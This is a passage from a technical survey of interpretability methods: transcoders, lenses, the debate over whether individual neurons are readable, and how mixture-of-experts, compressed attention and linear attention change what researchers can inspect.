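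A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the input of a feed-forward network and learns to predict that network's output:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Transcoders let researchers trace connections between features because a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, whereas an SAE only describes a state. For example, a feature in layer 5 adds its output direction to the residual stream, and a feature in layer 9 compares its input direction with the stream. With the normalisation scale fixed, the dot product of the two directions gives the strength of the direct link between the features. Researchers join many such links into a graph of how an answer came about. However, the graph describes the substitute network, and the transcoder's errors can hide a route that the original model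 uses, so researchers still need to test the links by intervening in the original model.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Property it requires | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Components add their outputs to one stream; a fixed scale and a linear unembedding follow | Shares no longer match the effect of removing a component |
| Logit lens | Intermediate vectors use roughly the same coordinates as the final vector | Readings can be confident and wrong, mostly in early layers |
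| Tuned lens | A linear map plus a constant can link each layer to the output, on text like the training text | Readings jump to the final answer or reflect the constant more than the input |
| J-lens | Derivatives run from each layer to the last, and a concept has similar effects across contexts and a single-token name | Effects cancel in the average, and longer or ambiguous concepts vanish |
| R-lens and J++ lens | As for the J-lens, plus suitable backward rules for normalisation and gating | Designs with expert routing or a matrix-valued stream need extra rules |
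| Activation patching | Two runs have matching components and token positions, and the transplanted state is one the network could normally reach | The effect may reflect misalignment or disruption; single patches can also miss interactions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are close to sparse sums of fixed directions | Features split, merge or change with the random seed, and the reconstruction drops content the model uses |
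| Transcoder | A separate feed-forward step maps one vector to one vector at each position | If routing sends tokens to different experts, one transcoder has to imitate many functions, and the traced links become unreliable |

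## Whether individual neurons can be read, and how design affects it

Most of the methods described so far require a researcher to choose or learn directions in the residual stream. Neurons are already separated by the architecture, so if a person could identify what each neuron does, inspection could start there without first training a dictionary. For several years most interpretability researchers thought this wouldn't work in language models. In late 2026 several groups argued that it does, and much of the resulting dispute is about what counts as reading a neuron.

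### Why neurons differ from stream coordinates

Take a rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$, and replace every vector $x$ in the residual stream with $Rx$. To compensate, replace each embedding vector $e$ with $Re$, each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$, each matrix $V$ that writes to it with $RV$, and each unembedding vector $u$ with $Ru$. Then

$$(WR^\top)(Rx) = Wx, \qquad (Ru)\cdot(Rx) = u\cdot x,$$

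so every query, key, neuron activation and logit is the same as before. Normalisation needs one preparatory step, which is to fold its learned constants into the matrices that follow. What remains is a division by the root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotation preserves length. Coordinate 17 of the stream therefore has no special status. (Training can still leave marks on single coordinates, because common optimisers set the step size separately for each weight.)

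The same trick fails inside a feed-forward layer. Such a layer computes $V\sigma(Kx)$, where the rows of $K$ are the neurons' input vectors and the columns of $V$ are their output vectors. Rotating the neurons by a matrix $Q$ would leave the function unchanged only if $\sigma(QKx) = Q\,\sigma(Kx)$, which is generally false because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs $(1,-1)$ and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Without rotation, the output is $(1,0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which $\sigma$ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The second neuron's output is now −1 instead of 0, so the layer subtracts that neuron's output vector from the stream.

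Researchers call the neurons' coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture's nonlinearity makes features more likely to line up with them. But training determines whether each neuron represents one concept, several, or only part of one.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of coordinates matters. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose the right verb form after a subject such as "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the gap between the logits of, say, "are" and "is". They then kept the top units, set the rest to their average activations, and computed

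$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average logit gap in the intact model, $m(C)$ is the gap when only the chosen units vary, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap when every unit is fixed at its average. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the feed-forward output, which has the same coordinates as the stream. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used those output coordinates, so neurons did worse partly because researchers tested them after the matrix $V$ had mixed them together.

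A better attribution method, with backward rules much like those of the R-lens, closed the rest of the gap. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons that the model computes at each token were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question that requires going from a city to its state to the state's capital, and changed the output by steering small groups of neurons that handled a single step.

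### The gated neuron

The neurons in most current models have a second input vector. The usual design, SwiGLU, computes

$$a_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(r_j\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, close to zero when $z$ is very negative, and never lower than about −0.28. The vector $g_j$ therefore works as a gate, while $r_j$ sets the sign and much of the size of the activation. With a gate input of 4, the activation is 7.9 if $r_j\cdot x$ is 2 and −7.9 if $r_j\cdot x$ is −2. With a gate input of −4, the same values of $r_j\cdot x$ give activations of only −0.14 and 0.14.

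So a gated neuron can act strongly in two ways, by adding its output vector $w_j$ or by subtracting it. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $r_j$ and $w_j$ leaves the output unchanged.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why a neuron's output deserves attention. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports that this neuron promotes "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its vector. An existing automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't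 mention John. Someone who looks only at those texts could easily conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions.

### Why neurons seemed unreadable

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions. Suppose two neurons have to represent three properties. Property A activates the first neuron, B activates the second and C activates both. When A and B occur together, they look the same as C. But if each occurs independently at one token in a thousand, they coincide at only one in a million, so the network can represent a third property with very few errors. The first neuron responds to both A and C, which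 may have nothing in common. A different assignment would have worked equally well, so the fact that A and C share a neuron is almost no evidence of how the network relates them.

Two results from 2023 gave convincing evidence that most individual neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic researchers had a person score the interpretability of neurons from a one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanation captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation for only 5,203 of them, about 1.7 per cent. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

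Some later work on vision had similar results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations.

### An architectural explanation

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Cammarata attributes the trouble in InceptionV1 to ordinary design faults that made its later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were. Designers have since changed architectures to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied such changes to InceptionV1 without altering its size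 or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent.

If the superposition account is right, a smaller network should also have to combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The small versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay, since the two accounts lead to different predictions and the experiment changes only one factor. However, the experiment used an image classifier, and "easily interpretable" is a human judgement.

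The essay also revisits the circuit that introduced the field to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature, which later neurons would recover from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

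On this account, the remaining polysemanticity mostly comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. The mixture looks arbitrary in the finished model, but saved snapshots from training can show how it developed.

### What counts as one job

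The main figures for language models come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on several choices, which a footnote in the essay sets out. The auditor has to decide how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic at full strength, but its weak activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditor also has to decide whether "strong" means a high percentile or a large fraction of the neuron's maximum, and whether closely related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, count as one. In small samples that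 Cammarata examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata presents the figures as a rough indication of how clean a network is and warns against treating them as precise.

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different tests, so the jump between them doesn't measure progress on one scale. The 2023 project tested whether a short text could account for most of the variation in a neuron's activation, including weak values. The 2026 audit checked whether the contexts that activate a neuron pole belong together. A neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" could well fail the 2023 test and pass the 2026 one. The newer standard is also easier to stretch, because a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two topics. A useful control would be to give the judge contexts from several different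 neurons and count how often it still decides that they belong together.

Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this difficulty by asking what a neuron contributes to the output. They read output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This criterion is narrow, since a neuron can meet it and still fire in unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron does, or have different functions at its two poles. The results are also limited by the lens, which identifies only single tokens and favours concepts with a steady effect.

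They also tested two other common objections. The first is that each layer uses its own coordinates, so researchers can't relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second is that facts are spread over too many neurons to follow, which is partly right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore read the concepts behind an answer without finding any one neuron that holds it, and switching off a single neuron would usually leave the fact in place.

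### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and a separate judge model had to work from the descriptions alone.

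The judge could distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even a description as vague as "places in the American West" might do well, because random passages rarely have anything to do with the state.

Simulation is a harder test and gives more evidence about cause. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. When the neuron fired strongly, the guesses repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this method could repair at best. The descriptions therefore capture most of what the neuron contributes when it is highly active. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion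 tokens.

Individual neurons are easiest to read when their activations are extreme. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions get more precise as activations get stronger. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others, though the researchers accept that some are truly polysemantic.

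In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a critic who posts as testingthewaters (2026) raised a different concern, about the texts used in such tests. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the critic asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on system prompts and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The critic also suggests a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should tell people more than they would learn by reading the prompt. A label such as "fires on text about Colorado" may not meet that standard.

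There is some evidence that individual neurons are useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training on labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore an easy first tool when no labelled data is available, but a developer with labels would usually get a better detector by training a classifier.

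### A smaller share of a larger number

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person would still need to know how many to read. To study this, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest neurons in each layer at each token and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.

Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. But each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, which they left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) includes the shared expert and puts the share of active neurons kept under the same rule at about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the figure to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

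The critics then fixed the permitted rise at 2.9 per cent and measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron at every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed at each token increased.

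| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are much larger than the 200 neurons that sufficed for subject–verb agreement, but the two experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues left unchosen neurons at their average activation over similar sentences, which preserved whatever those sentences had in common, including the expectation of a verb. The 200 neurons only had to determine whether the verb was singular or plural. inneratom-ai used ordinary text and set unchosen neurons to zero, so the remaining neurons had to produce the whole prediction. Fully explaining the prediction of one token in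 a large model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, while explaining one narrow choice may need only a few hundred. Narrow questions are the useful ones for most inspection, but inspectors have to know which ones to ask.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The critics had not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity. They also did not test the 90 per cent figure, for which they plan a separate labelling study. Their results limit what sparsity can show about readability but don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function.

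### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models that are well trained and close to full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not in their feed-forward (MLP) neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

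The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and all of their output vectors have to fit into a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so they must overlap. A researcher who can read each neuron knows what went into the stream, but still has to work out how later layers separate the contributions.

Attention raises a similar problem. Its value vectors pass through no elementwise nonlinearity, so one can rotate them within a head and undo the rotation in the head's output matrix. That part of the network therefore has no natural units, even if the neurons have good labels.

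### Models designed to be readable

A few researchers have tried to build a transformer whose parts are easier to separate. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two vectors, $x = x_t + x_e$. Only attention writes to the token stream $x_t$, which starts as the token's embedding, and only the feed-forward networks write to the context stream $x_e$, which starts at zero. Both kinds of layer can read the sum, so the split keeps their contributions separate without hiding anything from later layers.

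Kerce and Fox also divide the stream into one slice per attention head and restrict how content moves between slices. With fully independent mixing, the value, output and feed-forward matrices act on each slice alone. An intermediate design, Kronecker mixing, lets the heads exchange whole slices, each multiplied by a single number. For six heads, these numbers form a six-by-six table of how much passes from one head to another, which a person can read directly.

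In models of about 29 million parameters, fully independent mixing raised validation loss by 8 per cent over dense mixing, from 2.42 to 2.62. Kronecker mixing in attention, with ordinary feed-forward layers, raised it by 2.5 per cent. These figures probably understate the full increase, because every model in that comparison already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the model into two streams raised loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The two experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths, so one can't add the increases together. The training text was also a narrow collection of grade-school teaching material, which makes it hard to guess how much loss would rise in a large general model.

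Removing the token stream from a trained model raised loss by 36 per cent, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. The streams therefore carry different information, but these results don't show what a given direction within a stream means. The coordinates within each stream are still largely interchangeable.

Weight-sparse training, which Arora and colleagues list among the alternatives to learned dictionaries, forces most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections to trace. However, current chips are built for dense matrices and run little faster when zeros are scattered through them, so a sparse model can take as long to run as a dense one with far more nonzero weights.

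In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each layer has 768 tiny experts, and a router selects 38 of them for each token. Each selected expert reads the whole 768-dimensional stream but writes to just one coordinate, which no other expert in that layer writes to. Rotating the stream would spread each expert's output over many coordinates and break this rule, so the design gives the stream a privileged basis that an ordinary transformer lacks.

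To measure readability, a language model described each output coordinate from passages where that coordinate was strongly active, then applied the description to new passages. The score is how much better a coordinate's own description fits it than one borrowed from another coordinate. This guards against vague labels such as "common English words", which would fit every coordinate about equally well. Mankash and colleagues trained all three designs on 10 billion tokens with roughly the same computation per token.

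| Design | Total parameters | Loss | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5M | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274.2M | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7M | 2.220 | 0.268 |

The new design beats the dense model on both measures, though it has more than twice as many parameters. Its loss is about 9 per cent higher than that of the standard mixture of experts, which is the more relevant comparison for a developer who already uses experts, as Google does in Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The readability scores also measure output coordinates, not whether the neurons inside the experts are cleaner. In the other two designs these coordinates are free to rotate, so there is little reason to expect them to be readable. A better benchmark is the sparse autoencoder that Mankash and colleagues trained on the dense model's outputs, which scored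 0.489. The new design scored slightly higher and doesn't require training a second network.

The coordinates also passed some causal tests. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". Adding the values of seven coordinates from that prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the prediction from "sides" to "degrees". In another test, a detector read 15 coordinates to flag hazardous requests. Whenever it flagged a request, Mankash and colleagues added a stored pattern of seven coordinates taken from a refusal. The model then started refusing 99 of 100 hazardous requests and nine of 100 harmless ones. With the same procedure, the dense model started refusing two hazardous requests and no harmless ones. The researchers scored only the next token, so the test doesn't show whether the model would continue the refusal.

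## Differences among current architectures and what they break

Developers mostly change the transformer to make it cheaper to run or better at its tasks, and any effect on inspectability is a by-product. Some changes barely affect the methods described so far, but others remove something those methods rely on, such as a separate attention weight for every earlier token. The differences that matter most for inspection are in how a model splits text into tokens, how its attention stores earlier tokens, how many of its feed-forward units run for each token, and how many residual streams it keeps.

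### Tokens that don't line up

Two models seldom split a text into the same tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models have a vocabulary of 128 thousand tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), while Gemma 4's is about twice that size. A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so the same text usually takes fewer tokens. The fortieth token in one model may therefore belong to a different word from the fortieth token in the other, and matching the models' vectors by position can mean comparing states computed from different text.

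Suppose three models split the word " glutamine", with its leading space, as follows (the splits are invented):

| Model | Tokens | Characters covered at the end of each token |
|---|---|---|
| A | " glut", "amine" | 5, 10 |
| B | " gl", "ut", "amine" | 3, 5, 10 |
| C | " glu", "tamine" | 4, 10 |

The usual fix is to align the text by character and keep only the positions where both models end a token. A and B share two such positions, while A and C share only the end of the word. At a shared position, both models have processed exactly the same text, so their vectors can be compared, but the vectors don't necessarily serve the same function. Just before this word, for example, model A has to predict " glut" and model C has to predict " glu", so a lens could give different readings even if "glutamine" is the most likely next word for both.

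Predictions need a similar correction. If model A gives " glut" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "amine" 0.3, its probability for "glutamine" is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Much of the other 0.42 assigned to " glut" may belong to "gluten". Scoring only the first token is quicker, and Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) did this in *The Expert Strikes Back* whenever a tokeniser split a target word. This shortcut works when the first token is distinctive, which is not the case for " glut".

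Patching within a single model has the same alignment problem. Swapping "France" for "Italy" is easy if each is one token, but a three-token name shifts every later position. Researchers either choose names with the same number of tokens or patch only the last token of each. Crosscoders for two models need a token alignment for every text they train on.

Character alignment can't remove all the differences, because some of a model's computation exists only to handle the way words are split into tokens. In the open model OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues found a unit in an early layer that activates on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes further fragments of rare chemical terms. A model that stored "glutamine" as one token would have no separate position for "amine", so such a unit would be less useful.

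### Attention that points to a passage

In standard attention, every earlier token has its own key and value, and each head gives it one weight. Long texts take a lot of memory and computation because the model has to store all the keys and values and compare each new token with all of them. DeepSeek-V4 stores fewer keys and values. With a million tokens of context, V4-Flash, the smaller of its two models, needs about 10 per cent of the computation per token that the earlier V3.2 needs, and about 7 per cent of the storage for keys and values.

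The saving comes from merging neighbouring tokens. In simplified form, entry $i$ is

$$e_i = \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} s_j \odot c_j,$$

where the model computes $c_j$ from its state at token $j$, $s_j$ is a list of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. For each coordinate, the weights add up to one across the block. The merged entry then serves as both key and value.

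V4-Flash has 43 layers. The first two attend only to the last 128 tokens, and the rest alternate between two kinds of compression. The lighter kind makes one entry for every four tokens, but each entry draws on eight tokens because neighbouring blocks overlap. A small scoring step then selects up to 512 entries for the attention heads to use. The heavier kind makes one entry for every 128 tokens and uses all of them. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

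For a text of 100,000 tokens, a lightly compressed layer has about 25,000 entries and a heavily compressed one about 780. If a head in the heavily compressed layer puts a weight of 0.9 on one entry, the information came from somewhere in a passage of 128 tokens, about a paragraph. The weights $s_j$ can't narrow this down to one token because they differ between coordinates. One coordinate of the entry could come mostly from "France" and the next mostly from "capital".

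The design also complicates interventions. A fairly recent token can reach a head by two routes, on its own and as part of a merged entry, so blocking one route may leave the other open. The selection step is also abrupt, since a small edit may push an entry out of the top 512 and drop its weight straight to zero. The J-lens depends on derivatives, which don't capture such jumps.

The formula for $e_i$ does allow a partial repair. If a head gives entry $i$ the weight $a_i$, what it carries from that entry is

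$$a_i e_i = \sum_j a_i\,(s_j \odot c_j),$$

which is a sum with one vector per token. Direct logit attribution can then give each token its own share of the logit. The software has to hold fixed the normalisation that DeepSeek applies to each entry, and reproduce how the model encodes position. The result shows what each token contributed to the content. It can't show how well each token matched the query, because the model compared the query with the merged entry as a whole.

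#### Layers that share entries

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a successor that breaks another assumption, that each layer builds its keys and values from its own vectors. For attention to distant text, the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers all build their entries from layer 20's output vectors, and some layers reuse an earlier layer's entries and selections.

Suppose a researcher changes the vector at a country's name in layer 30, thousands of tokens before the question about it. In an ordinary transformer, later tokens could pick up the change in the next layer. In V4.1-Flash, the information about distant text available to the upper layers is fixed at layer 20, so the change can travel only through the short window of recent tokens. A patching experiment would show that the country's position stops affecting the answer by the middle of the network. Zahedi and colleagues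 saw a similar cut-off in Gemma-3-4B, but that model had learned the timing, whereas V4.1-Flash's design would impose it for distant tokens.

Some of the vectors may not exist, because most prompt tokens skip most of the model's upper half. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. A researcher could compute the missing vectors, but they would not have contributed to the answer.

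#### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear-attention layers store no separate entries for earlier tokens. They keep one matrix $S$ per head and update it at every token. In a common form,

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older content fade. A matrix of 128 by 128 holds 16,384 numbers whether the model has processed ten tokens or a million. Some recent models mix such layers with ordinary ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for instance, uses linear attention in three of every four layers.

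There is no table of attention weights to plot, but one can recover an equivalent by writing out the sum:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(\gamma_{j+1}\cdots\gamma_t\right)(k_j\cdot q_t)\,v_j.$$

The number in front of $v_j$ acts as an attention weight, though it can be negative and the numbers needn't add up to one. For example, if two tokens have keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$, there is no fading, and the query is $(1,0)$, the head returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. The query matches the first token's key, but the output also includes much of the second token's value because the two keys overlap. Over a long text, many such overlaps build up in the same matrix.

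To compute these weights, a researcher has to record the keys, values and fading factors at every token, because the final matrix doesn't show what each token contributed. Some newer versions also erase part of the old content with each update. In these versions, each earlier token still has a single weight, but that weight depends on the keys of all the tokens after it. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size state, but its coordinates fade at different rates, so one weight per token is not enough.

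Most other methods carry over, because these layers still add their output to the residual stream. Lenses and probes on the stream still work, and researchers have found many similar features in Mamba and ordinary transformers. Researchers can also patch by swapping the whole matrix $S$ between two runs. This tests the effect of everything the head has kept from the text so far, but it can't separate one token's contribution from another's.

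### Experts that run for some tokens only

The output of a mixture-of-experts layer is a weighted sum over the few experts that its router selects:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_i$ is the router's weight for expert $i$. Each layer of V4-Flash has 256 experts to choose from and runs six of them, plus a shared expert. The model has 284 billion parameters in total but uses about 13 billion per token.

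In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron in an unselected expert has no activation because the model never computes it, whereas an ordinary neuron has one at every token, even if it is close to zero. Treating the missing value as zero would confuse an input that didn't match the neuron with a token that the router sent elsewhere. Patching activations between two prompts is difficult for a related reason, because the prompts may use different experts, leaving no matching activation to swap in. A small edit to one vector can also change the router's choice in a later layer, which may bring in a different set of neurons.

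Direct logit attribution still works because the output is still a sum, so each expert can be assigned a share of the logit. It is harder to tell whether an expert is a unit that people can describe, as they might describe a neuron.

#### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues make the strongest case that it is. In 12 models, they first tested whether a probe limited to one neuron could detect concepts such as a part of speech or a piece of code. Probes worked better on neurons in experts than on neurons in dense models, and the advantage grew as the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family with 7 billion.

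The comparison favours the mixture models somewhat. For each concept, the researchers kept the best probe from any layer, and in mixture models from any expert as well, which gave those models many more chances to produce a good one. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so inneratom-ai's objection about presorted tokens applies here too.

They then studied whole experts rather than neurons. For each expert, they collected the 20 texts in which it added the largest vectors to the residual stream, and a language model wrote a one-sentence label based on them. A second model used the label to try to separate ten new texts that strongly engaged the expert from ten that engaged others. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. The labels were often narrow. One expert closes brackets in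 LaTeX, the typesetting language, and another completes abbreviations from role-playing games.

To test whether the labels predict an expert's effect, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert might activate on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the chosen expert was either the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and any of them with a positive contribution would qualify. The control is more convincing, because the router didn't select the expert in 80 per cent of cases when the sentences were written for other experts. But the test measured direct contributions, and the researchers didn't delete an expert to see whether the prediction changed.

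#### Explaining the router

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied the router's choices in *RouterInterp* and found less clear-cut specialization. They used features from sparse autoencoders to predict which experts would run in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with an F1 score of 0.73. They then took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and grouped all the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster, but on average they fell into 11.3, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. Experts therefore have some coherence, but much less than a label such as "the medical expert" implies.

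Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, unrelated features seldom occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, which is the argument for superposition applied to experts. Second, developers train routers to spread the load evenly, so if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to send tokens from the same subject to many experts. DeepSeek-V4's training includes a penalty for uneven load within single sequences, although with a very small weight.

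Descriptions built from several features predicted the router's choices with a score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens each expert receives. On OLMoE the method scored 0.60. Labels from Herbst and colleagues scored above 0.8 for most experts in the same model, but they were tested only on how well they identified the texts that engage an expert most. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but the gap resembles the pattern for neurons, which are also easiest to describe at their strongest activations. A label may be accurate for the texts that engage an expert most and still leave out much of what the expert does on other texts.

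In the first three expert layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts based on its vocabulary ID, regardless of context. These assignments are arbitrary, so they have no theme to interpret.

#### What an expert contributes

An expert can be selected and still do little. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output $y$ of a layer. Before the autoencoder cuts off weak features, the strength of feature $i$ is a dot product with $y$ plus a constant, so it splits exactly into one part per expert:

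$$f_i = \sum_{j \in T} g_j\,(w_i \cdot E_j(x)) + b_i.$$

They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token. In layer 30 the router's largest weight averaged 0.23, but the leading expert supplied 51 per cent of the positive input to an active feature. An expert counted as dominant if it supplied at least a fifth of a feature's input on average over the corpus. Between 57 and 62 per cent of features in the three layers had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts dominated almost none of the same features.

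When GPT-5.5 described the features that each expert in layer 30 dominated, the experts fell into 11 broad domains with finer divisions inside them. For example, one expert handled Java and Android, and another handled front-end web code. This looks more orderly than the result from Lasy and colleagues, but the two teams studied different models and asked different questions. A router may select an expert in many different cases, while the expert contributes strongly in only some of them. Zhuo and colleagues also counted only positive contributions, so an expert that mainly suppresses features would not appear in their results.

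These results make experts a useful place for an inspector to start looking, but they don't justify ruling out an expert because its label seems irrelevant.

#### Dictionaries that follow the router

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each expert its own small dictionary of 512 features and used it only when the router selected that expert. On one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, these dictionaries explained 51.8 per cent of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with dictionaries of the same size but shuffled pairings between experts and dictionaries explained 38.7 per cent, and another with as many features, organised by the order in which the router ranked the experts, explained 48.1 per cent.

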